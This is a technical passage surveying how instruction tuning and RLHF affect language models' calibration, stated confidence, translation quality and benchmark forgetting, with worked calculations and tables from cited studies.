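If the reference model was calibrated, the answers it gave with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time. The assistant's top answers are the same, so its accuracy stays at 70% while its confidence rises to 95%. This would produce the similar exam scores and worse calibration that OpenAI found in GPT-4.

The advantage in reward doesn't have to be large. InstructGPT's β was 0.02, so a scaled advantage of 2 means a difference in reward of only 0.04. At that difference, the reward model predicts that a contractor would prefer the first answer 51% of the time.

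This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs end after a limited number of updates and may stop far short of it. It also assumes that all the other answers get the same reward, and that the reward model gives a higher reward to the answer that was already more likely. If the other answers had the same advantage instead, the first answer's probability would fall from 70% to 24%. If the reward model could identify the correct answer to each question, training would raise accuracy along with confidence, so calibration would not necessarily get worse.

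A further assumption is that the effect carries over from everyday conversations, which supply most RLHF prompts, to exam questions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) supports this assumption, finding that preference collapse, in which preference training makes a model favour certain responses too much, also affects multiple-choice questions.

Sharpening also changes what the probabilities represent. A quiz contestant who is 70% sure of B should still answer B every time. Likewise, when an assistant assigns 95% to B, that may be the chance that it will reply "B" rather than the chance that B is right. Tian and colleagues similarly note that reinforcement learning rewards putting probability on the preferred answer, not matching how often each answer occurs.

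### Temperature repair

If post-training has made the probabilities too extreme, a tester can flatten them. Temperature scaling replaces each option's probability p_i with

p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the model's first choice, and hence its accuracy, stays the same.

Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of RLHF assistants that they had trained in the same way as Bai and colleagues. The assistants looked badly miscalibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The result matches Bai and colleagues' test of gender bias, in which an RLHF model behaved much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

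If each of the 100 invented questions above has two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers 95% confidence to 76% and 60% confidence to 54%. The answers originally given at 95% were right 75% of the time, and those given at 60% were right 65% of the time, so ECE falls from 0.17 to about 0.03 while the model still gets 73 questions right.

A single temperature works best if training has sharpened every answer in the same proportion, which the RLHF formula doesn't guarantee. Suppose the favoured answer always has a scaled reward advantage of 2, however likely it was before training. The table shows what happens to three calibrated answers when a tester chooses the temperature that exactly corrects the middle one.

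| Reference model | After RLHF | At a temperature of 3.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 64% |
| 70% | 95% | 70% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 78% |

After the correction, confidence is too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest. Kadavath and colleagues succeeded with a single temperature, which suggests that the sharpening in their assistants was closer to proportional. But they called the test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

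In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token to account for uneven sharpening. They fit the predictor on ordinary instruction-tuning data and report calibration 10 to 50% better than earlier methods achieved on three language benchmarks.

Changing the temperature has less effect on the words a model uses to express confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that, at the maximum temperature, models were still more likely to use phrases that signal certainty than phrases that signal doubt.

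### Instruction tuning and RLHF

In experiments on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF does not do most of the damage to calibration, although the sharpening formula might suggest that it does. They instruction-tuned the model on either Alpaca, a set of examples generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They used the same number of examples from each and trained for three epochs. Then they measured ECE on MMLU with five solved examples, on predicting the next token of ordinary text, and on predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage.

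Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, especially over more epochs, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. The synthetic Alpaca examples harmed calibration the most. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the examples' lack of variety, since an OpenAI model had expanded them from only 175 starting tasks. After one epoch on the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base LLaMA-7B, perhaps because it had learned to follow the test's instructions, but its calibration worsened in later epochs.

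The pattern over epochs makes overfitting a likely cause. Each instruction comes with a single example answer, and the loss keeps falling as the model gives that answer more probability. Pretraining data contains many continuations of similar passages, which keeps the model's probabilities spread out. After several passes through a small set of examples, the model can give each example answer nearly all the probability, and some of that confidence may carry over to new questions.

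With LoRA, which trains a small addition to the parameters, expected calibration error (ECE) often changed by only about 0.001 as training epochs increased, while the fully tuned model's ECE became visibly worse.

Zhu and colleagues then applied PPO to the Alpaca-tuned model, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. Three epochs of PPO caused no significant further loss of calibration, and they concluded that RLHF has little effect on the calibration of a model that has already had instruction tuning. But they used LoRA for the RLHF stage too, and their results show that LoRA protects calibration. Alpaca tuning had also already made the model overconfident, so its calibration may have had less room to get worse.

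OpenAI's plot doesn't contradict these results, because it doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF. Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that instruction tuning alone can damage calibration, at least in a 7-billion-parameter model. Testing whether RLHF also does so would require a full RLHF run on a model that is still well calibrated.

### Confidence stated in words

Users of a closed assistant often can't see its probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. Tian and colleagues compared probabilities with stated confidence on five assistants, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA.

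To estimate computed confidence, they had the assistant answer each question ten times and took the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judged whether two answers meant the same thing. For stated confidence, they asked the assistant for one or more guesses with a probability for each, and used its top guess. The table compares the two methods' ECE, using four guesses for stated confidence.

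| Assistant | TriviaQA, computed | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, computed | SciQ, stated | *TruthfulQA*, computed | *TruthfulQA*, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
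| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often with less than half the error. Asking for several guesses was important to this result. With a single guess, the ECE of ChatGPT's stated confidence on SciQ was 0.234, hardly better than that of its computed confidence, and both Claude models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than their computed confidence. Tian and colleagues compare the effect of asking for several guesses to psychology research in which people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives first. Asking the assistant to reason step by step before answering did not help.

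The assistants could also express confidence in phrases such as "almost certain". Tian and colleagues converted these to percentages using either a survey of 123 people or the share of answers the assistant got right when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. The second conversion brought Llama 2's ECE on *TruthfulQA* down to 0.047, but it requires questions with known answers.

A lower ECE did not always mean more useful confidence. Tian and colleagues also measured each assistant's accuracy on only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over different cut-offs. On TriviaQA, using stated confidence raised this score from 0.869 to 0.896 for ChatGPT but lowered it from 0.865 to 0.816 for Llama 2. Llama 2's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it was worse at identifying which answers were right.

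Temperature scaling improved computed confidence less here than in Anthropic's experiment. ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.256 to 0.180 on SciQ and from 0.451 to 0.317 on *TruthfulQA*. This may be partly because Tian and colleagues estimated probabilities from how often ten answers agreed, while Anthropic's researchers could use their models' exact probabilities. When all ten answers agree, the estimate is 100%, and temperature scaling can't change it because 1 raised to any power is still 1. An answer with a true probability of 90% can then get the same score as one with 99.9%.

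These results suggest that an assistant can retain some information about its own reliability after its answer probabilities stop reflecting it. But that information may be fairly general. An assistant could state lower confidence on obscure questions because people tend to find them hard, even if it has no information about what it has learned itself.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of log probabilities from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. This is the paper's only comparison of confidence before and after training. They also measured the stated confidence of five assistants, but not that of the base models.

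### Reward models that favour confident answers

Preference training can also affect stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for responses that people had rejected.

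*Relying on the Unreliable* reports a similar bias against expressions of doubt. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with a confident phrase 0.82, and statements with a hedge −1.86. The model did not simply reward the strongest wording, since plain statements scored higher than those with a confident phrase.

If reward models give higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, training on those scores should make a model state high confidence more often. Leng and colleagues first compared instruction-tuned models with their PPO and DPO versions on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 with each answer. The PPO and DPO versions mostly gave the highest ratings, while the instruction-tuned models used a wider range.

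They then ran PPO themselves on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested the models on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They write that ordinary PPO raised expected calibration error (ECE). When Mistral answered directly, ECE rose on five of the six datasets, by less than 0.02 each time. For Llama 3, however, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons.

Accuracy explains most of this. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy recovers the average confidence. On CommonsenseQA, answering directly, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% and its ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173, so its average stated confidence would have risen from 92.6% to 93.7%. By the same calculation, PPO raised Llama 3's confidence in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but it raised accuracy by more in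 most of them.

Another version of the experiment shows the reward model's influence more clearly. Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the ordinary reward model, which now scored those confidence statements directly. On CommonsenseQA, the resulting Llama 3 model had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.222, which implies an average stated confidence of 99.7%. Ordinary PPO may have had a small effect mainly because its prompts did not ask for a confidence score.

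Leng and colleagues offer two repairs. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a response's reward is one unit above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to it and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For a response one unit below average, the signs are reversed. Neither repair needs questions with known answers, because both use the reward model's rating of a response as a proxy for its correctness.

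When Llama 3 answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, the second repair lowered its ECE from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046, with slightly higher accuracy. But the model barely improved at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, scoring 0.584 instead of 0.582 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The repair seems to have mainly lowered the model's confidence overall. It also didn't correct extreme overconfidence on GSM8K, the mathematics test, where Llama 3 got about 10% of the problems right without step-by-step reasoning and its ECE was still 0.80.

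### Retraining an assistant to restore calibration

Developers can also repair calibration in a finished assistant with further training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* describes fine-tuning assistants with calibration as an explicit aim. Across several models and preference-training methods, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO, ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065.

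The researchers found that preference-trained models are typically in a "calibratable" regime, where fine-tuning can restore calibration without reducing performance. Further fine-tuning to raise performance moves a model into a "non-calibratable" regime, where this is no longer possible. For most assistants, then, poor calibration would be a reversible effect of training, but a developer who wants the highest benchmark score may have to accept some of it.

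*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct its assistant's confidence. The researchers worked with pairs of base and assistant models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. This approach requires access to both models and makes sense only if the base model is better calibrated than the assistant.

### Recent assistants without a base score

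Many published calibration figures come from a single version of a model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while answers with similar confidence from GPT-3.5 were right only 55% of the time. This comparison shows that a newer model can be much better calibrated than an older one on the same test, but it doesn't show how post-training affected either model.

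Stated confidence can still be very poorly calibrated in more recent measurements. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano annotate text. The models judged how funny an edited headline is (Humicroedit) and how much a sentence conveys a feeling of being in control (EmoBank's dominance scale). The table gives the results before and after two repairs. The second repair, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability of being right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

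| Model and task | ECE as stated | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | Brier as stated | Brier after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Humicroedit | 0.329 | 0.136 | 0.031 | 0.337 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5-nano, Humicroedit | 0.270 | 0.130 | 0.008 | 0.320 | 0.233 |
| GPT-5-mini, EmoBank dominance | 0.624 | 0.351 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5-nano, EmoBank dominance | 0.446 | 0.327 | 0.007 | 0.348 | 0.102 |

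Platt scaling almost eliminates the calibration error, but it can do this even when the model's confidence is uninformative, because replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy gives an ECE of 0. On the EmoBank task, GPT-5-mini's figures would fit a model that states about 78% confidence on average, agrees with the human label about 15% of the time, and after scaling has a confidence of about 15% for every answer. On Humicroedit, the Brier scores after scaling are close to the 0.25 that a model would get by giving every answer 50%.

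People disagree about the judgements these tasks require, so part of the error may come from the labels. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were poorly calibrated on both tasks, but without scores for their base models, we can't tell whether training made calibration worse. A base model's stated confidence is also hard to measure, because the model may not answer when asked how sure it is. A few-shot prompt that gives a confidence after each solved example could get around this, although those numbers would probably influence the ones the model writes.

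## Translation: overlap scores, learned metrics and human judges

Some of the largest losses in the experiments above were in translation. InstructGPT's BLEU score fell, and adding pretraining text only partly restored it. Lin and colleagues also measured a steady decline in BLEU, which rewards a translation for sharing word sequences with a human one. An assistant that translates worse will usually score lower, but an assistant can also lose points by answering the text instead of translating it, adding a preface or comment, replying in the wrong language, or wording a correct translation differently from the reference.

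### The overlap counted for one sentence

*How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2023) gives two correct translations of the German sentence "Bis auf die E 95 02 wurden alle Lokomotiven zerlegt." Microsoft Translator produced "With the exception of E 95 02, all locomotives were dismantled," and GPT-3.5 produced "All locomotives were dismantled except for the E 95 02."

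The table shows how four other replies would score if the human reference translation had matched Microsoft's wording. Each fraction is the share of the reply's word sequences that also occur in the reference, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Reply | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference, after "Here is the translation:" | 11/15 | 10/14 | 9/13 | 8/12 | 1 | 70.1 |
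| The reference, with "no locomotives" for "all locomotives" | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 1 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5's translation | 8/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0.90 | 35.5 |
| The German sentence, left untranslated | 3/10 | 2/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0.90 | 0 |

The preface lowers the score by 30 points, as much as an error that reverses the meaning. GPT-3.5's correct translation scores half as high as the translation with that error, because moving one phrase to the end breaks nearly all the longer matching word sequences. The same preface would lower the score less on a longer sentence.

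BLEU pools these counts over a whole test set, so one long answer to a question the model should have translated can cancel out several good translations.

### Answering a question instead of translating it

Kim and Park (2024), in *InstaTrans*, compared a base model and its assistant on text likely to cause this mistake. They wanted to translate English training examples for assistants into Korean, so the text often consisted of questions and instructions.

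The two models were TowerBase and TowerInstruct, from the translation company Unbabel. As *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains, Unbabel made TowerBase by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 on text in ten languages, including Korean, and on translated text. It then tuned TowerBase on translation and related tasks, such as correcting machine translations, to make TowerInstruct. One would therefore expect TowerInstruct to translate better.

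Kim and Park had both models translate 400 items each from ARC, MMLU and TruthfulQA. They scored the translations with BLEU and COMET, a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. COMET estimates a translation's quality by comparing it with the source and a reference. The table also includes GPT-3.5 and two versions of SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model that Kim and Park trained to translate.

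| Model | ARC, BLEU | ARC, COMET | MMLU, BLEU | MMLU, COMET | *TruthfulQA*, BLEU | *TruthfulQA*, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerBase | 38.8 | 79.0 | 28.4 | 77.5 | 19.8 | 83.4 |
| TowerInstruct | 22.1 | 72.9 | 16.2 | 70.9 | 19.2 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.1 | 74.5 | 30.3 | 78.9 | 38.0 | 82.9 |
| GPT-3.5, with a stricter prompt | 51.4 | 83.7 | 39.8 | 83.7 | 45.1 | 86.5 |
| SOLAR base, trained to translate | 53.3 | 82.7 | 46.1 | 83.0 | 54.8 | 88.5 |
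| SOLAR assistant, trained to translate | 50.8 | 81.2 | 45.6 | 82.9 | 52.8 | 87.7 |

TowerInstruct scores below TowerBase throughout. Kim and Park attribute this to TowerInstruct answering the text instead of translating it, but they don't report how often that happened. The *TruthfulQA* results show that BLEU can miss a loss, because the two models' BLEU scores are almost equal but TowerInstruct's COMET score is 17 points lower.

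GPT-3.5's results support the explanation. Kim and Park used a stricter prompt to tell the model not to answer questions or follow instructions in the text. They also split the text into sentences and had the model return the translations through a function call, a structured format normally used to operate software. These changes more than doubled GPT-3.5's BLEU score on ARC without any training, so the model could already translate the questions much better than its first score indicated. The same changes did not always help GPT-4, whose BLEU score rose by 7 points on MMLU but fell by 9 on TruthfulQA.

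The SOLAR results come closer to measuring translation ability itself. Kim and Park trained the base model and its assistant on the same 5,000 examples, which GPT-4 had translated. The training input was only the English text, with no request to translate it, so both versions learned to translate whatever they received. The version that started from the assistant scored 0.5 to 2.5 BLEU and 0.2 to 1.5 COMET lower. That could be a small loss from assistant training, but with one training run each it could also be chance. When GPT-4 rated how completely the two versions translated another set of examples, the one that started from the assistant scored higher, at 85.4 out of 100 against 81.9.

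### BLEU, learned metrics and professional translators

An assistant has less reason to reply to ordinary text instead of translating it, so wording matters more. Hendy and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) on 18 translation directions, using WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022, and compared it with the top-ranked WMT system for each direction.

They scored the translations with BLEU, COMET and COMETkiwi. COMETkiwi is related to COMET but is computed from the source and the translation alone, so a translation doesn't lose points for differing from a reference. They also hired professional translators to rate 425 pairs of differing translations for each combination, again by comparing them with the source. GPT-3.5 had five solved examples in its prompt. In each cell below, the WMT system's score comes first and GPT-3.5's second.

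| Translation | BLEU | COMET | COMETkiwi | Rated higher by translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 64.2, 47.5 | 89.0, 86.9 | 82.5, 82.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| German to French | 58.4, 39.3 | 85.7, 83.2 | 79.5, 80.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| Chinese to English | 33.5, 23.8 | 81.0, 81.1 | 77.7, 78.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| English to Chinese | 44.8, 43.7 | 86.7, 87.0 | 82.0, 82.2 | GPT-3.5 |
| English to Icelandic | 33.3, 16.3 | 86.8, 76.0 | 81.8, 74.1 | WMT system |
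| English to Hausa | 20.1, 8.5 | 79.8, 72.6 | 61.5, 58.5 | WMT system |

From German to French, GPT-3.5 scored 19 BLEU lower than the WMT system, but professional translators preferred GPT-3.5's translations. From English to Icelandic, it scored 17 BLEU lower and its translations were worse. The size of a BLEU gap therefore doesn't show whether quality has fallen. COMET also scored the WMT system higher in the first two rows, which suggests that it shares some of BLEU's bias because it uses a reference translation. COMETkiwi's scores matched the translators' judgements more closely.

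GPT-3.5's wording lowered its BLEU score more on some kinds of text than on others. Chinese news stories tend to open with set phrases, and Hendy and colleagues found that systems trained on many translated articles reproduced the usual English equivalents, while GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of English news. GPT-3.5 scored 23.3 BLEU on these stories, against 31.3 for the WMT system, but their COMET scores were almost the same (81.7 and 82.1). On Chinese conversations, GPT-3.5 had the higher BLEU score.

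Free wording may not come from assistant training, however. Hendy and colleagues note that PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, also did poorly on word-overlap measures. They found that GPT-3.5 departed further from the source's word order than Microsoft Translator when translating into English, and more often added a full stop that the source lacked. They attribute such habits to learning to predict text, which a base model also does. Rewording can explain a fall in BLEU during post-training only if the assistant rewords more than its own base model. Hendy and colleagues tested only assistants, so their results don't show whether it does.

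Hendy and colleagues also report losses that rewording can't easily explain. Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT scored far below text-davinci-003 on English to Russian by every measure, with 19.0 BLEU against 27.5 and a COMETkiwi score of 70.4 against 82.2. They don't identify the cause, which could be poor translation, unwanted comments or replies in the wrong language. On German to French, adding one good example raised text-davinci-003's COMETkiwi score from 76.1 to 80.8. Hendy and colleagues think the example helped the model write in the right language.

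Scoring the published GPT-3 and InstructGPT translations with COMETkiwi, or asking translators to compare them, could help explain InstructGPT's lower BLEU scores. If the lower scores came mostly from rewording, the gap between the models should largely disappear on these measures.

### Assistants in the WMT rankings

WMT's organisers rank systems by human ratings each year. In 2024 they mostly switched to Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which professional annotators mark the errors in a translation and then give it an overall score. The organisers cluster systems whose ratings do not clearly differ, so several systems can share first place.

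In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report results for 11 language pairs, nine of them from English. Anthropic's assistant Claude 3.5 Sonnet won in nine pairs, more than any other system. Unbabel's Tower-v2, a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in translation, won in eight. The professional human translations used as references reached the winning cluster in seven.

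The next year's organisers chose harder texts and used human judges for about half of the 30 language pairs. They used ESA for most of these. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators classify each error by type and severity. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) that Google's assistant Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, winning in 14 pairs. Human references reached the winning cluster in six of 15 pairs.

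Learned metrics were misleading in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Tower-v2 came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic ranking, probably because it had used COMET to choose among candidate translations and the organisers also used COMET to rank the systems. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one pair on automatic scores but did considerably worse with human judges. The organisers had warned of this bias when they released the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025).

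These rankings are strong evidence that a general assistant can translate as well as specialised systems, at least in the languages tested. They are weaker evidence about how assistant training affects translation, because they don't compare the winning assistants with their base models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro could each have lost some ability during post-training and still won, if they started from much better base models than their competitors. The rankings are also relative, so the winner may still be poor in a language that every system translates badly.

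The human rankings for 2026 are due at the end of October, when WMT (2026) meets in Budapest. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would judge every submitted system and that the organisers' own tests of language models would focus on open-weight models, which often have a public base version to compare them with.

### Translation and general assistance in one model

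Training for translation can also damage an assistant's other skills. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found that Tower-v2's answers to general requests beat those of Qwen2.5 72B, an ordinary assistant, only 4% of the time. They then trained new models to handle both translation and general requests. In the table, chat is the win rate against Qwen2.5 72B in five languages, as judged by Llama 3.3 70B. The translation scores are averages over three sets of target languages, measured with XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET.

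| Model | Chat | IFEval | 7 major languages | 15 languages | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower-v2 70B | 4.0 | 51.2 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| Tower+ 72B | 54.5 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50.0 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| Tower+ 9B | 33.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4 | 66.9 | 81.9 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 |

Tower+ 72B became a competent assistant while translating about as well as Tower-v2. Rei and colleagues first continued pretraining an existing model on text in many languages, including translations. They then used instruction tuning, with translation tasks making up about 22% of the examples, followed by preference training and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

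Rei and colleagues measured the stages separately on the 9-billion-parameter model. Continued pretraining raised its average translation score by 3.3 points over all languages but made it worse at chat. Preference training improved both. OpenAI and Lin and colleagues had found the opposite. The difference may come from the preference data, which included professional linguists' corrections of earlier Tower translations and so rewarded the model for translating well. The training method may matter too, since DPO barely improved translation in their trials and a weighted variant worked better. The final stage made no measurable difference to translation.

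Human judges still need to check the improvement in translation. Rei and colleagues used COMET to select some of the preferred translations, then checked those choices with another metric and Llama 3.3. XCOMET may favour a model trained this way, much as automatic scores favoured Tower-v2 at WMT.

Tower+ also handled requests that combine translation with other instructions, such as converting dates to another format. On an English-to-Chinese test of such requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how well models followed the instructions on a scale from 1 to 6, giving Tower-v2 3.14 and Tower+ 72B 5.55. Two other translation models, ALMA-R and GemmaX, did not translate at all until Rei and colleagues removed the extra instructions. TowerInstruct had the opposite problem, treating ordinary text as instructions.

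Results for less common languages depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen2.5 72B scored 8 points lower over all 24 languages than over the seven major ones, while GPT-4o scored less than 2 points lower. When Rei and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 14B and the smaller Gemma 2 9B the same continued pretraining and instruction tuning, the Qwen model still translated worse, especially into less common languages. An assistant may therefore translate poorly into Icelandic or Hausa because its base model never learned the language well.

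## Independent comparisons of released models

Outside researchers who compare a base model with the assistant trained from it can run tests that the developer didn't report, and choose prompts that suit both models. But they seldom know exactly what the developer did to turn one into the other, and the assistant may answer in a format that their scoring program can't parse.

### OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models

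In 2022 and early 2023, outsiders could use several related OpenAI models through the company's public interface. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes the order in which they were developed. OpenAI released code-davinci-002 in 2022 for writing code, and it became the base model for the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI then made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, introduced RLHF to make text-davinci-003, and adapted that model for chat as gpt-3.5-turbo. Fu, Peng and Khot had tried to map the same family in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

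If each step in the series added only one kind of training, a drop in score from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 would point to instruction tuning as the cause, and a drop from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 would point to RLHF. Fu, Peng and Khot were interested in such losses, and a reader's summary, *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, lists a trade-off between instruction tuning and learning from examples in the prompt among their themes.

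The order of the models, however, doesn't show how much data OpenAI used at each step, what the data contained, or whether OpenAI changed anything else at the same time. It is also unclear whether text-davinci-003 continued from text-davinci-002 or started again from code-davinci-002. Comparing text-davinci-003 with the original GPT-3 would mix the effect of training on code with that of assistant training.

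In Hendy and colleagues' translation tests, ChatGPT scored far below text-davinci-003 from English to Russian. The loss could come from the chat training, different data or a smaller model. OpenAI charged less for gpt-3.5-turbo than for text-davinci-003, which would be consistent with a smaller model. The larger comparisons of base models and assistants use open-weight models.

### Counting individual answers

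Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. They compared the models question by question, because an average can hide losses. If a model learns the name of one US president and forgets another, its score stays the same, but a user who asks about the forgotten president is worse off.

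They define two quantities for a set of questions:

- forgetting, F = the share that the model got right before training and wrong after it
- backward transfer, BT = the share that it got wrong before and right after

The change in accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right only after training (BT) minus the share it gets right only before training (F). A model that scores 70% both before and after may have answered the same questions correctly each time, or it may have started getting 10% of the questions wrong and a different 10% right.

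Some of these changes are only luck. On a multiple-choice test, a model may guess correctly before training and guess wrongly afterwards. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that the model either knows the answer or picks at random from k options. Wrong guesses then outnumber lucky ones by k − 1 to 1, so if accuracy is a, the share of lucky guesses is

(1 − a) / (k − 1)

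A model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions gets 20% wrong, so about 6.7% of its answers are lucky guesses, and it really knows 73.3%. To estimate the forgetting due to chance, Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it, and subtract the result from F:

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

F_true = F − F_chance, or 0 if that is negative

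Suppose accuracy on the four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and the model gains no new right answers. F is then 0.10, F_chance is 0.067 × 0.30 = 0.02, and the corrected figure is 8%. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for the same example, which doesn't follow from their formula.

The chance correction for backward transfer is the same size, so subtracting both corrections doesn't change the difference between gains and losses unless either the gains or the losses reach 0.

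### Apparent forgetting in an unchanged model

The correction is probably too small, because a model that had to guess at a question before training will often have to guess again afterwards, and a random guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. The correction assumes that these questions are no harder than the rest after training.

If a model scores 80% on a four-option test and takes it again without having changed, three quarters of its lucky guesses turn into wrong answers, which is 5% of all questions. The formula subtracts only 0.067 × 0.20, or 1.3%, so the other 3.7% would count as forgetting.

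Real models don't guess evenly between the options, and a model that makes the same mistake every time produces fewer of these flips. But random sampling also causes flips. Harmon and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, so the wording, and sometimes the answer, differed from one run to the next. If a model answers a question correctly in 80% of attempts, both before and after training, the question will count as forgotten in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of comparisons. The small standard deviations in their tables don't rule this out, since every comparison contains a similar number of random flips.

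The results for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that its developers trained further by reinforcement learning on computers in many places, give an idea of the size of this effect. The model showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training had left it largely unchanged. If so, random flips amounted to roughly 1.3% in each direction after the correction. Weaker models would probably produce more random flips because they are less certain of their answers. Comparing two runs of each base model would give the right figure to subtract.

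### Instruction tuning in Qwen2.5

Harmon and colleagues divided the benchmarks into groups and compared base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with the assistants made from them. Each table cell lists forgetting, then backward transfer, both as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

| Group | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 7.0, 10.8 | 5.4, 17.5 | 3.9, 8.7 | 3.7, 7.5 |
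| Culture | 11.7, 7.9 | 16.5, 5.2 | 14.0, 5.3 | 15.2, 3.0 |
| Logic | 10.9, 10.2 | 8.4, 14.6 | 5.5, 13.3 | 4.6, 9.0 |
| Knowledge | 6.8, 13.3 | 15.0, 7.5 | 23.4, 5.1 | 15.3, 7.7 |
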